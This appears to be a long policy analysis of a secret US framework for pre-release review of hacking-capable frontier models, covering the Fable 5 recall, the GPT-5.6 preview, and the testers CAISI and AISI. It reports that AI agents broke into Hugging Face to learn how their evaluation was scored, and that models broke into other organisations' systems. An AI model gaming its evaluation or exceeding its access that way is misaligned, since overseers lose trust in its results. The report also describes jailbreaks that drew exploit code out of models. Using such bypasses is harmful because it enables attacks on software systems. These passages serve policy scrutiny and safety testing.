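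It is also unclear who decides when a review is over. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but the people briefed said that various officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who implemented the order. In November the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies from the Defense Department, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Changes like this are harder on companies when the rules depend on understandings with particular officials.

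### The refusal to release the records

Officials announced on 3 August that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe its contents. A White House official told Axios that the contents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

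Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Within about two weeks it had received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. They revealed little more than the names of two senior White House technology officials involved in the discussions, as Marcus (2026) shows in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

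Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for these arrangements. GOLD EAGLE is a related clearinghouse that coordinates the finding and fixing of software vulnerabilities.

The government refused on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November and noted that it came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The index of what it withheld is informative in itself:

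| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The framework is only seven pages long. The government was clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so at least some early decisions can't have followed the final text. The record the government cited on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE was a draft of an executive order.

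The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or only parts of it may be classified. The government also claimed that it couldn't separate out any part for release, which is hard to believe because the framework's main deadline is already in a public order. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

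The government does not appear to have published the framework by early December. The administration has been more open about a separate accord on how companies police themselves. Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed it on 29 September, and he posted the text online the same day (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 3 December the White House announced that the six signatories are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord deals with internal controls and doesn't explain how the government reviews a model before release.

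### The case for secrecy

One argument for secrecy is that companies can train models for a published test. Suppose the government tests models on 100 hacking tasks and covers any that solve at least 60. If a developer knows the tasks and its model solves 65, it can train the model to fail ten of them. The score drops to 55 and the model is no longer covered, although it is just as good at hacking. A model could also be covered by mistake if the tasks leak onto the internet and end up in its training data. A model that could solve only 55 may memorise the answers to ten more and pass the threshold without being any more dangerous.

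This is a strong reason to hide the tasks and the scoring. The Hugging Face break-in strengthens it, since OpenAI's agents attacked the company mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. A government now has to keep its tests secret from the models as well as from their developers.

The companies with the most to gain from gaming the test are the ones the government talks to, and the order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Keeping the framework from a small software firm or a member of Congress does little to prevent gaming, because neither could train a frontier model to fail the test even with all the answers. Bot Mutiny doesn't list preventing gaming among the grounds for the refusal.

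Secrecy also keeps attackers from learning what the government checks and which attack methods American agencies consider most promising. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, presents the reviews mainly as a way for the government to get a head start on new capabilities, which it would want to keep private for both attack and defence. The column concedes that drug approval and car safety don't depend on secret tests. It also suggests that the government doesn't yet have much to hide. If so, publishing the framework would do little damage.

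The government says it drew the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Attackers could also use a published list of partners to identify organisations with access to an unreleased model that is good at hacking. However, Anthropic published the names of Project Glasswing's launch partners in April, so at least some companies consider this risk acceptable. The criteria for choosing partners are much less sensitive than the partners' names.

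Critics of the secrecy mostly accept that some of it is justified, but they disagree about how much. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text and terms, the identities of the participants and an account of how the government grants access, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. A Cato Institute analysis, reposted as Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, also calls for the evaluation criteria to be published. If detailed enough, these could reveal which kinds of attack the government tests for. That is some reason to refuse Cato's request, but there is very little reason to withhold most of what Protect Democracy seeks.

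### Planning without the rules

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from a company that uses frontier models but doesn't build them. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion, a small firm that makes AI software for litigators. In a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), Rothrock says he lost access to Fable 5 without warning in the middle of four large projects in June, and was without it for 18 days.

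Legion tunes its software to the behaviour of each model it uses, and changing models sets its work back by weeks. Since June, Rothrock has had to consider moving some of his few engineers from product development to backups, such as models that run on the company's own machines and software that can switch between suppliers. He can't tell whether this would be prudent or wasteful without knowing what leads the government to intervene. His other developers are in Canada, and the June directive barred foreign nationals, so he doesn't know whether it is safe to keep hiring there. He doesn't oppose strict reviews, and says a business can plan around rules it can see.

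This hurts innovation even if no model is released late. Engineers who build backups aren't building products, and customers who fear a shutdown may not buy. But the evidence is one firm's account, written to support a lawsuit, and it includes no estimate of the loss.

Publishing the framework might not help Legion much either. The government suspended Fable 5 under its export-control powers, which the June order didn't change. The framework is seven pages about a voluntary review, and it may not cover when officials would use those powers again. If so, Rothrock would usefully learn that the framework isn't what he should worry about, but he still wouldn't know whether to build the backups.

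Large developers have seen the framework, so secrecy doesn't stop them from planning, but the people briefed on it said that its key terms are undefined. Publishing the framework would let outsiders see that it is vague but wouldn't make it clearer. The government would have to write clearer rules to make launch dates more predictable for Anthropic or OpenAI, whether or not it published them.

### Whether secrecy favours large firms

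On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They accept that some portions may have to stay confidential, but warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies capture the regulator and entrench the use of their models.

The framework's secrecy could favour large firms. A smaller lab whose models are getting close to the threshold can't prepare for a review as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can, and it had no chance to comment on the draft. The disadvantage affects few companies for now, because developers of less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework and so avoid the 30-day wait. A lab that is catching up might even gain from a review that slows only the leaders.

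The effect on open-weight developers depends on their customers. Nolan reports that some developers expect the exclusion to help them because they face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

That fear assumes that customers know which models the government has reviewed. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place, CBS News reports, but a company can choose to announce one. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". A buyer who heard this couldn't tell what the government had tested or whether Astra had done well, but might still trust Astra more than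 an open-weight model that couldn't get a review.

The advantage is clearest among the companies that use the models. According to Rothrock, about a hundred approved organisations reportedly get covered models before release. They can fix their products before rivals that aren't on the list can, as in Project Glasswing. These rivals can't find out why they were left out or how to apply.

Nobody has measured these effects. Neither the letter nor Nolan identifies a lab that lost customers or postponed a model because it hadn't seen the framework, and the framework is too new for statistics on market shares. The claim that secrecy favours large firms is plausible, and the evidence supports it well on unequal access to information, but it is still a guess that secrecy has already changed which firms succeed in the market.

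### Accountability

Outsiders must be able to check a test that is meant to reassure the public. According to the Cato analysis, companies that use a model need to know, if something goes wrong, whether they made a mistake or the evaluators missed a flaw. They can't tell unless they know what the evaluators looked for.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Protect Democracy accuses the administration of having used regulation to reward some companies and punish others. That may be unfair to the officials who run the reviews, but they can't easily clear themselves, because outsiders can't tell a neutral decision from a biased one without knowing the criteria.

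Congress has been working on its own rules without the text of the framework. According to Protect Democracy, GOLD EAGLE depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress also had to decide that autumn whether to extend them. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led framework, told Nolan that the work should be done where people can see and question it.

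Keeping the framework unpublished also harms safety. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and outside evaluators published long reports on what had gone wrong. The evaluators can't know whether the government now tests for the same failure, so they may duplicate its work or skip tests they wrongly assume it runs.

### What the government could publish without the tests

The government could publish much of what companies want to know about the framework without giving away the tests.

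| Part of the rule | What outsiders know | What they don't know | Would publishing it reveal the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Closed-source models with dangerous hacking abilities | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean | Not if described in words; an exact threshold might |
| Deadlines | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | When the 30 days start, whether a repair restarts them, how long the partner stage lasts | No |
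| Decision-maker | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | Who ends a review | No |
| Appeal | The order creates no rights that a court can enforce | Whether a company can ask for a second opinion | No |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | The criteria and how to apply | No, though names could attract attackers |
| Test tasks and scoring | They concern hacking | Nearly everything else | Yes |

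Scope is the hardest of these to publish, because companies could aim just below a precise threshold. The government could instead announce which models it will not review, such as any model that is no better at hacking than one already on general sale. Small labs would know that they were outside the rule, and attackers would learn nothing about the classified benchmarks. The government would have to update this exemption with each major release, and labs would still need a way to compare their models with the ones on sale.

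Part of any appeal would have to be secret, because a company can't dispute a classified result in public. The government could still publish who hears appeals and how many days they have to answer. A developer with a finished model may care more about that deadline than about the reasons for the decision, because an appeal with no time limit would undo the benefit of a 30-day review.

Publishing these parts would help outsiders more than the largest labs. Startups could apply for early access, and customers could ask a supplier whether its model had been through the review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would learn little from the text itself, but they would benefit if officials had to define the terms before publishing them, and if a public deadline made it embarrassing for the government to keep a model past it.

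## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: two releases held up by the US government

The US government held up two frontier models in June 2026, while officials were still writing the framework. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after three days on sale, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its first customers got it. The government had not published a standard that either company could have tried to meet beforehand, so the delays are a fair test of the industry's complaint about unclear rules.

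### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. According to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release. If that is right, Fable 5 had already been through a review very similar to the one the executive order was meant to set up.

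Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

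Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, so the company can't prepare for it.

In the letter, officials raised the concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Lutnick didn't explain why these two models needed restricting, and Anthropic says it got no details of the concern in writing. A foreign intelligence service could find a use for almost any strong model, so Anthropic could learn little from the stated reason about what to fix, and other developers couldn't tell whether their models would be next.

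### The weakness that Amazon reported

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour and not hacking in general.

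Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could do the same. The company says that when it repeated the work, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tried could also produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from its smallest and cheapest line.

Anthropic's other defence is that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are very probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic says Amazon's method got some requests within this margin past the classifiers, but none that were dangerous.

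That is a good answer if nobody could have extended the method to more harmful tasks. Officials couldn't be sure of that on 12 June, so a short stop while they checked would have been easy to defend. Eighteen days is harder to defend on the published evidence, though the government may have had evidence it didn't publish. The comparison with other models is also Anthropic's own. But iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that on 14 June more than 80 outside security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

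Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, the company wrote, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". That follows, but nobody outside the government knows whether this was the standard. Officials may have meant something more limited, such as a narrow jailbreak in a model that is exceptionally good at hacking without its safeguards. Few other models would fail that test, but developers would still have to guess how much hacking ability would lead to a recall.

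It is also unclear whether the government gave Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They wanted to know whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the model before ordering it offline, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what criteria would end the restriction, how long a decision would take and who would make it, all of which a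 developer under an ordinary rule could have looked up.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list at any time. He found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for another four days. The government evidently relied more on who the users were than on how well the model was protected, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

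The letter also restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the order had barred from using it. Anthropic's staff rely on the newest models for coding and research, so a dispute about access can slow the development of later models. Anthropic has not estimated how much work it lost.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. In his letter, seen by Reuters, he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the passage.

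Anthropic described its promises in more detail. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and share its replacement safeguards for testing. It will also provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. These promises could make the next review quicker, since officials will have seen the model earlier, but they don't limit how long the government can take.

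The model did not change much. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, and flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The dispute therefore continued to affect users after the model returned, which a count of days offline does not capture.

Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the public had to wait for the new ones. Officials could reply that strong safeguards may still have a gap worth closing. But developers usually repair software while it is in use, and Anthropic might have trained the classifier just as quickly with Fable 5 online. Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready, so outsiders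 can't tell how many of the 18 days the repair needed.

The government still influenced access to Mythos 5 after the legal controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about expanding access to other American and foreign partners, and on 9 July the model was available only to a narrow set of American organisations. Excluded Glasswing partners abroad waited longer than 18 days, even though they no longer needed an export licence.

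### A scale for judging jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a way to decide how seriously to take such a report. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale with four criteria:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack.
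4. How easily other people could find the method.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second. A government using the scale could have asked for a fix within a set number of days and reserved recalls for the worst cases.

The scores would still be open to dispute. A developer selling a model has an incentive to rate a jailbreak as minor, and a rival that reports one has an incentive to rate it as serious, so someone independent would have to do the scoring. Even so, the first criterion would have required both sides to run the comparison with other models at the start, which Anthropic thinks settled the matter.

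A published scale would also make it easier to judge whether politics played a part. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some readers will suspect that the June order was retaliation. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against this, because it suggests that officials were worried about a class of models. But only Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

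### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 customers first

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials had been able to preview its capabilities. The national cyber director's office and the White House's science policy office then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners.

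On Wednesday, 24 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told his staff that day about the limited release. In a memo on Thursday, reported by The Information, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The preview began on Friday, 26 June, with roughly 20 partners.

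CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. By 7 July, the company had what a source called a green light, and it released the model to the public on 9 July, almost exactly when Altman had hoped.

A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability. The comparison had some basis. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark called ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic was not given even a comparison, but "Mythos-like" still does not specify a threshold. Sol was below "Critical", the top threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but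 did not put together a complete attack on its own.

OpenAI agreed to give the government the names of the preview partners and to keep testing during the preview. It had already strengthened the safeguards and, before the preview, had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a single older type of chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to Quartz, Altman later described the review as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. He didn't specify the concerns, so it is hard to say how much safer the model became between 26 June and 9 July.

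The preview was also of some use to OpenAI, which wanted to find out whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work and fix any problems before more people got access. The company also said it was releasing the model in phases because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use it. So the public might have waited a few days anyway.

GPT-5.6 might also have come out before 26 June if OpenAI had not been talking to the government. Those talks had started by 12 June, so at least 27 days passed between the first contact and the general release. The 13-day preview is the best available measure of the delay, but the true delay could be longer or shorter.

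### Testing, yes; choosing the customers, no

OpenAI complied but objected. On the day the preview began, it wrote that it didn't think this sort of government control over access "should become the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step to take while it worked with the administration on the executive order's framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases".

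The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers." Safety tests are meant to establish whether a model is safe enough to sell. When officials approve each buyer, they also decide which businesses get a better tool first, even if the model has passed every test.

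Selecting users can be justified when a model is dangerous, and Anthropic chose its own for Project Glasswing. A company can also misuse that choice by favouring its largest customers or its investors. But a customer that OpenAI turns away can go to another supplier, which is impossible if the government bars it from every model of this class. Altman also confirmed in July that OpenAI and the administration were discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned part of a developer and also approved its customers would find it hard to appear neutral.

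The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This is consistent with the executive order, which doesn't authorise licensing, but less consistent with what other officials were doing. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman against a public release without prior approval from the agencies (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*). When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he wrote publicly that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" it (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI could legally have refused, but few companies would have taken that chance in a week when an order from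 the same department was keeping their closest rival's best models offline.

### What caused the two delays

Uncertainty about the rule explains most of the Fable 5 delay. The model had been tested before launch, and Anthropic could not have known that a report like Amazon's would lead to a recall. Nearly all of the 18 days were avoidable if Anthropic was right about the danger, but if the government was right, some of them went into a necessary repair.

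Testing took up much of the GPT-5.6 delay. The unclear rule still contributed, because officials had known about the model for at least two weeks before the preview, and CAISI could perhaps have done its work in those weeks if there had been a set procedure. The requirement to satisfy all relevant agencies made matters worse, since nobody had published a list of them. Altman later named the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director as participants. No account of either case mentions a queue that would suggest a shortage of testers.

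OpenAI limited the damage by not promising customers a release date. It had said only that general release would come "in the coming weeks", so it could launch two days after the go-ahead. Anthropic couldn't do the same because its customers were already using the model. Small firms such as Rothrock's had built it into their projects before the recall. A review that delays an unannounced model harms its users much less than a recall of the same length.

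### Astra, reviewed after the framework existed

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI flagship to come out after the government finished the framework, and it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and said it would test the model with government agencies and safety organisations, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

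Neither OpenAI nor the government has said how long the review lasted. On 7 August OpenAI described the government tests as still to come, and by 2 September Altman had told a reporter that the administration had reviewed the model. If the tests began after the August announcement, they took at most 26 of the 30 days the order allows, and possibly far fewer.

According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the process "productive" and pointed out that it was voluntary ("But we of course did it"). He said that close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. He had been much less satisfied in June, and he was now speaking the day before a launch, with a regulator to keep on good terms with, so his praise is weak evidence that the process worked well.

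The release itself is better evidence. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Pro and Business customers began to get it a day later, and Plus customers a few hours after them, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. The most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers. Astra therefore spent about one day in limited release, compared with 13 for GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI rated Astra a level higher.

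There are at least two possible explanations besides the framework. First, OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. It mentions no government hold. Officials could have tested the model during those weeks without delaying the release further. Second, Astra had better safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reviewer had less to object to. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for Sol.

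The framework was still largely unclear when OpenAI needed it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, companies that had been briefed still didn't know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. By then OpenAI had been through one review and knew which officials to call, advantages that a company submitting its first model would not have.

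### Release dates before and after June

If unclear government intervention slows frontier releases in general, the gaps between flagship models should have grown after June. A few release dates are public. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with Pro and Thinking versions* (2026), and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, according to *7 milestones in the Claude timeline for 2026*, and Fable 5.2 in November, according to claudefa.st's *Every Claude Model*.

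Fable 5.1 came out in September, most likely in the first days of the month. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists updates to the leading models of Anthropic, Meta and Google among the launches in the same week as Astra. This provides only one approximate release date for Google, which isn't enough to measure the time between its releases.

| Model | Public release in 2026 | Days since the model above it |
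|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July (preview 26 June) | 77 (64 to the preview) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 54 |
| Fable 5.1 | early September | about 85 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | about 60 to 90 |

Before June, OpenAI's interval between releases was 49 days. The interval that included the government's request was 77 days, and the next was 56. The company then seems to have sped up again. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that it pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September. But OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) show that customers were using a version of GPT-6.1 by 26 October, which was at most 53 days after Astra's release.

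A delay like the one in June may not show up in the average interval between releases. The two intervals from GPT-5.5 to Astra total 133 days, an average of 66.5. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and Astra on the same day as it did, the intervals would have been 64 and 69 days, with the same average. A hold on one model changes the average only if it also delays the next one. Without the hold, the three intervals would have ranged from 49 to 69 days. That 20-day spread is larger than the 13-day delay the government's request appears to have caused, so a delay of this size is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

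Anthropic's average interval between releases grew after June, from 54 days to about 85. But the table leaves out Opus 4.8, which was available by the time Fable 5 came out, and Opus 5, which Anthropic launched by early August. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 is cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Including both models halves the averages, to 27 days before June and about 43 after it, but the interval still grows by more than half. OpenAI's figures are just as sensitive to which models are counted. In February, the company deployed the first model it treated as highly capable at hacking. If that model counts as a flagship, OpenAI's average interval before June falls from 49 days to somewhere between 27 and 41, depending on which day in February it was deployed.

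The longer gaps have several possible causes besides the government. Both companies paused training during the summer after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had just introduced a new and larger class of model, and OpenAI chose to hold Astra back. Every American frontier developer worked under the same administration, so there is no unaffected one to compare them with. A dozen dates from two companies aren't enough to separate these causes, and twice as many probably wouldn't be either.

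Release intervals also don't reflect the longer of the two disruptions. The table lists Fable 5 under 9 June, the day Anthropic launched it, so the 18 days when nobody could use it don't change any of the table's numbers.

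## Who runs the tests: government institutes and the proposed industry body

Very few people can test a frontier model well, and their methods are immature. Either problem could slow releases even if the rules were clear. So far the shortage of testers has mostly led to shorter tests, because testers have to fit their work to the launch date. If a law required a full test before every release, developers would have to wait their turn for testing.

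### CAISI and AISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation in the British government's science department.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a two-year loan | roughly $80 to $90 million |
| Staff | less than a third of AISI's | more than three times CAISI's |
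| Power to block a release | none | none |
| Access to models | voluntary agreements | voluntary agreements |
| Published findings | stopped in June 2026 | summaries in developers' system cards, and its own reports |
| Head | acting since July 2026 | Henry de Zoete |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press puts it at eight times, and the figures differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan. In Transformer's view, AISI also has more influence within its own government than CAISI does. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

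In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had renegotiated its older agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part. NIST didn't say how long the evaluations took or whether any release had waited for one.

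The White House soon had CAISI take the announcement down. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models, but the public and other researchers no longer saw the results, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

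CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department didn't say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money.

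None of this would have mattered much to the two releases that the government held up in June. Officials were arguing about what to do with the models, and more testers would not have shortened that argument. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, which Treasury, Commerce and White House officials made among themselves.

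### When a shortage becomes a queue

Frontier developers tend to release models close together. In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all launched new models or updates. Suppose a law had required 20 business days of testing at a government institute that could test two models at a time, and all four companies had submitted their models on the same day. Two would have finished after four weeks, while the other two would have waited four weeks to start and finished after eight. If the institute could have tested four models at once, nobody would have waited. Clearer rules would have helped only by letting the companies foresee the queue and book a place in it.

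Congress has considered paying for more testers. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but Transformer reports that it is unlikely to pass this Congress. A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, the most that House spending rules currently allow. It would also write CAISI's duties into law, making it harder for a future administration to sideline the centre. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do "a little bit more" of what it already does.

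The industry disagrees on whether a stronger CAISI would slow it down. David Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could delay deployment whichever agency runs it. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, wants the centre to have more money and responsibility. A company that expects the government to test its models anyway may prefer a well-staffed centre it already knows.

### What the testers found

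AISI's results for two of the summer's models are public because the developers included summaries in their system cards. The published results mostly concern weaknesses in the models' safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations and see at once how it had labelled each request. OpenAI says it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks by launch, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

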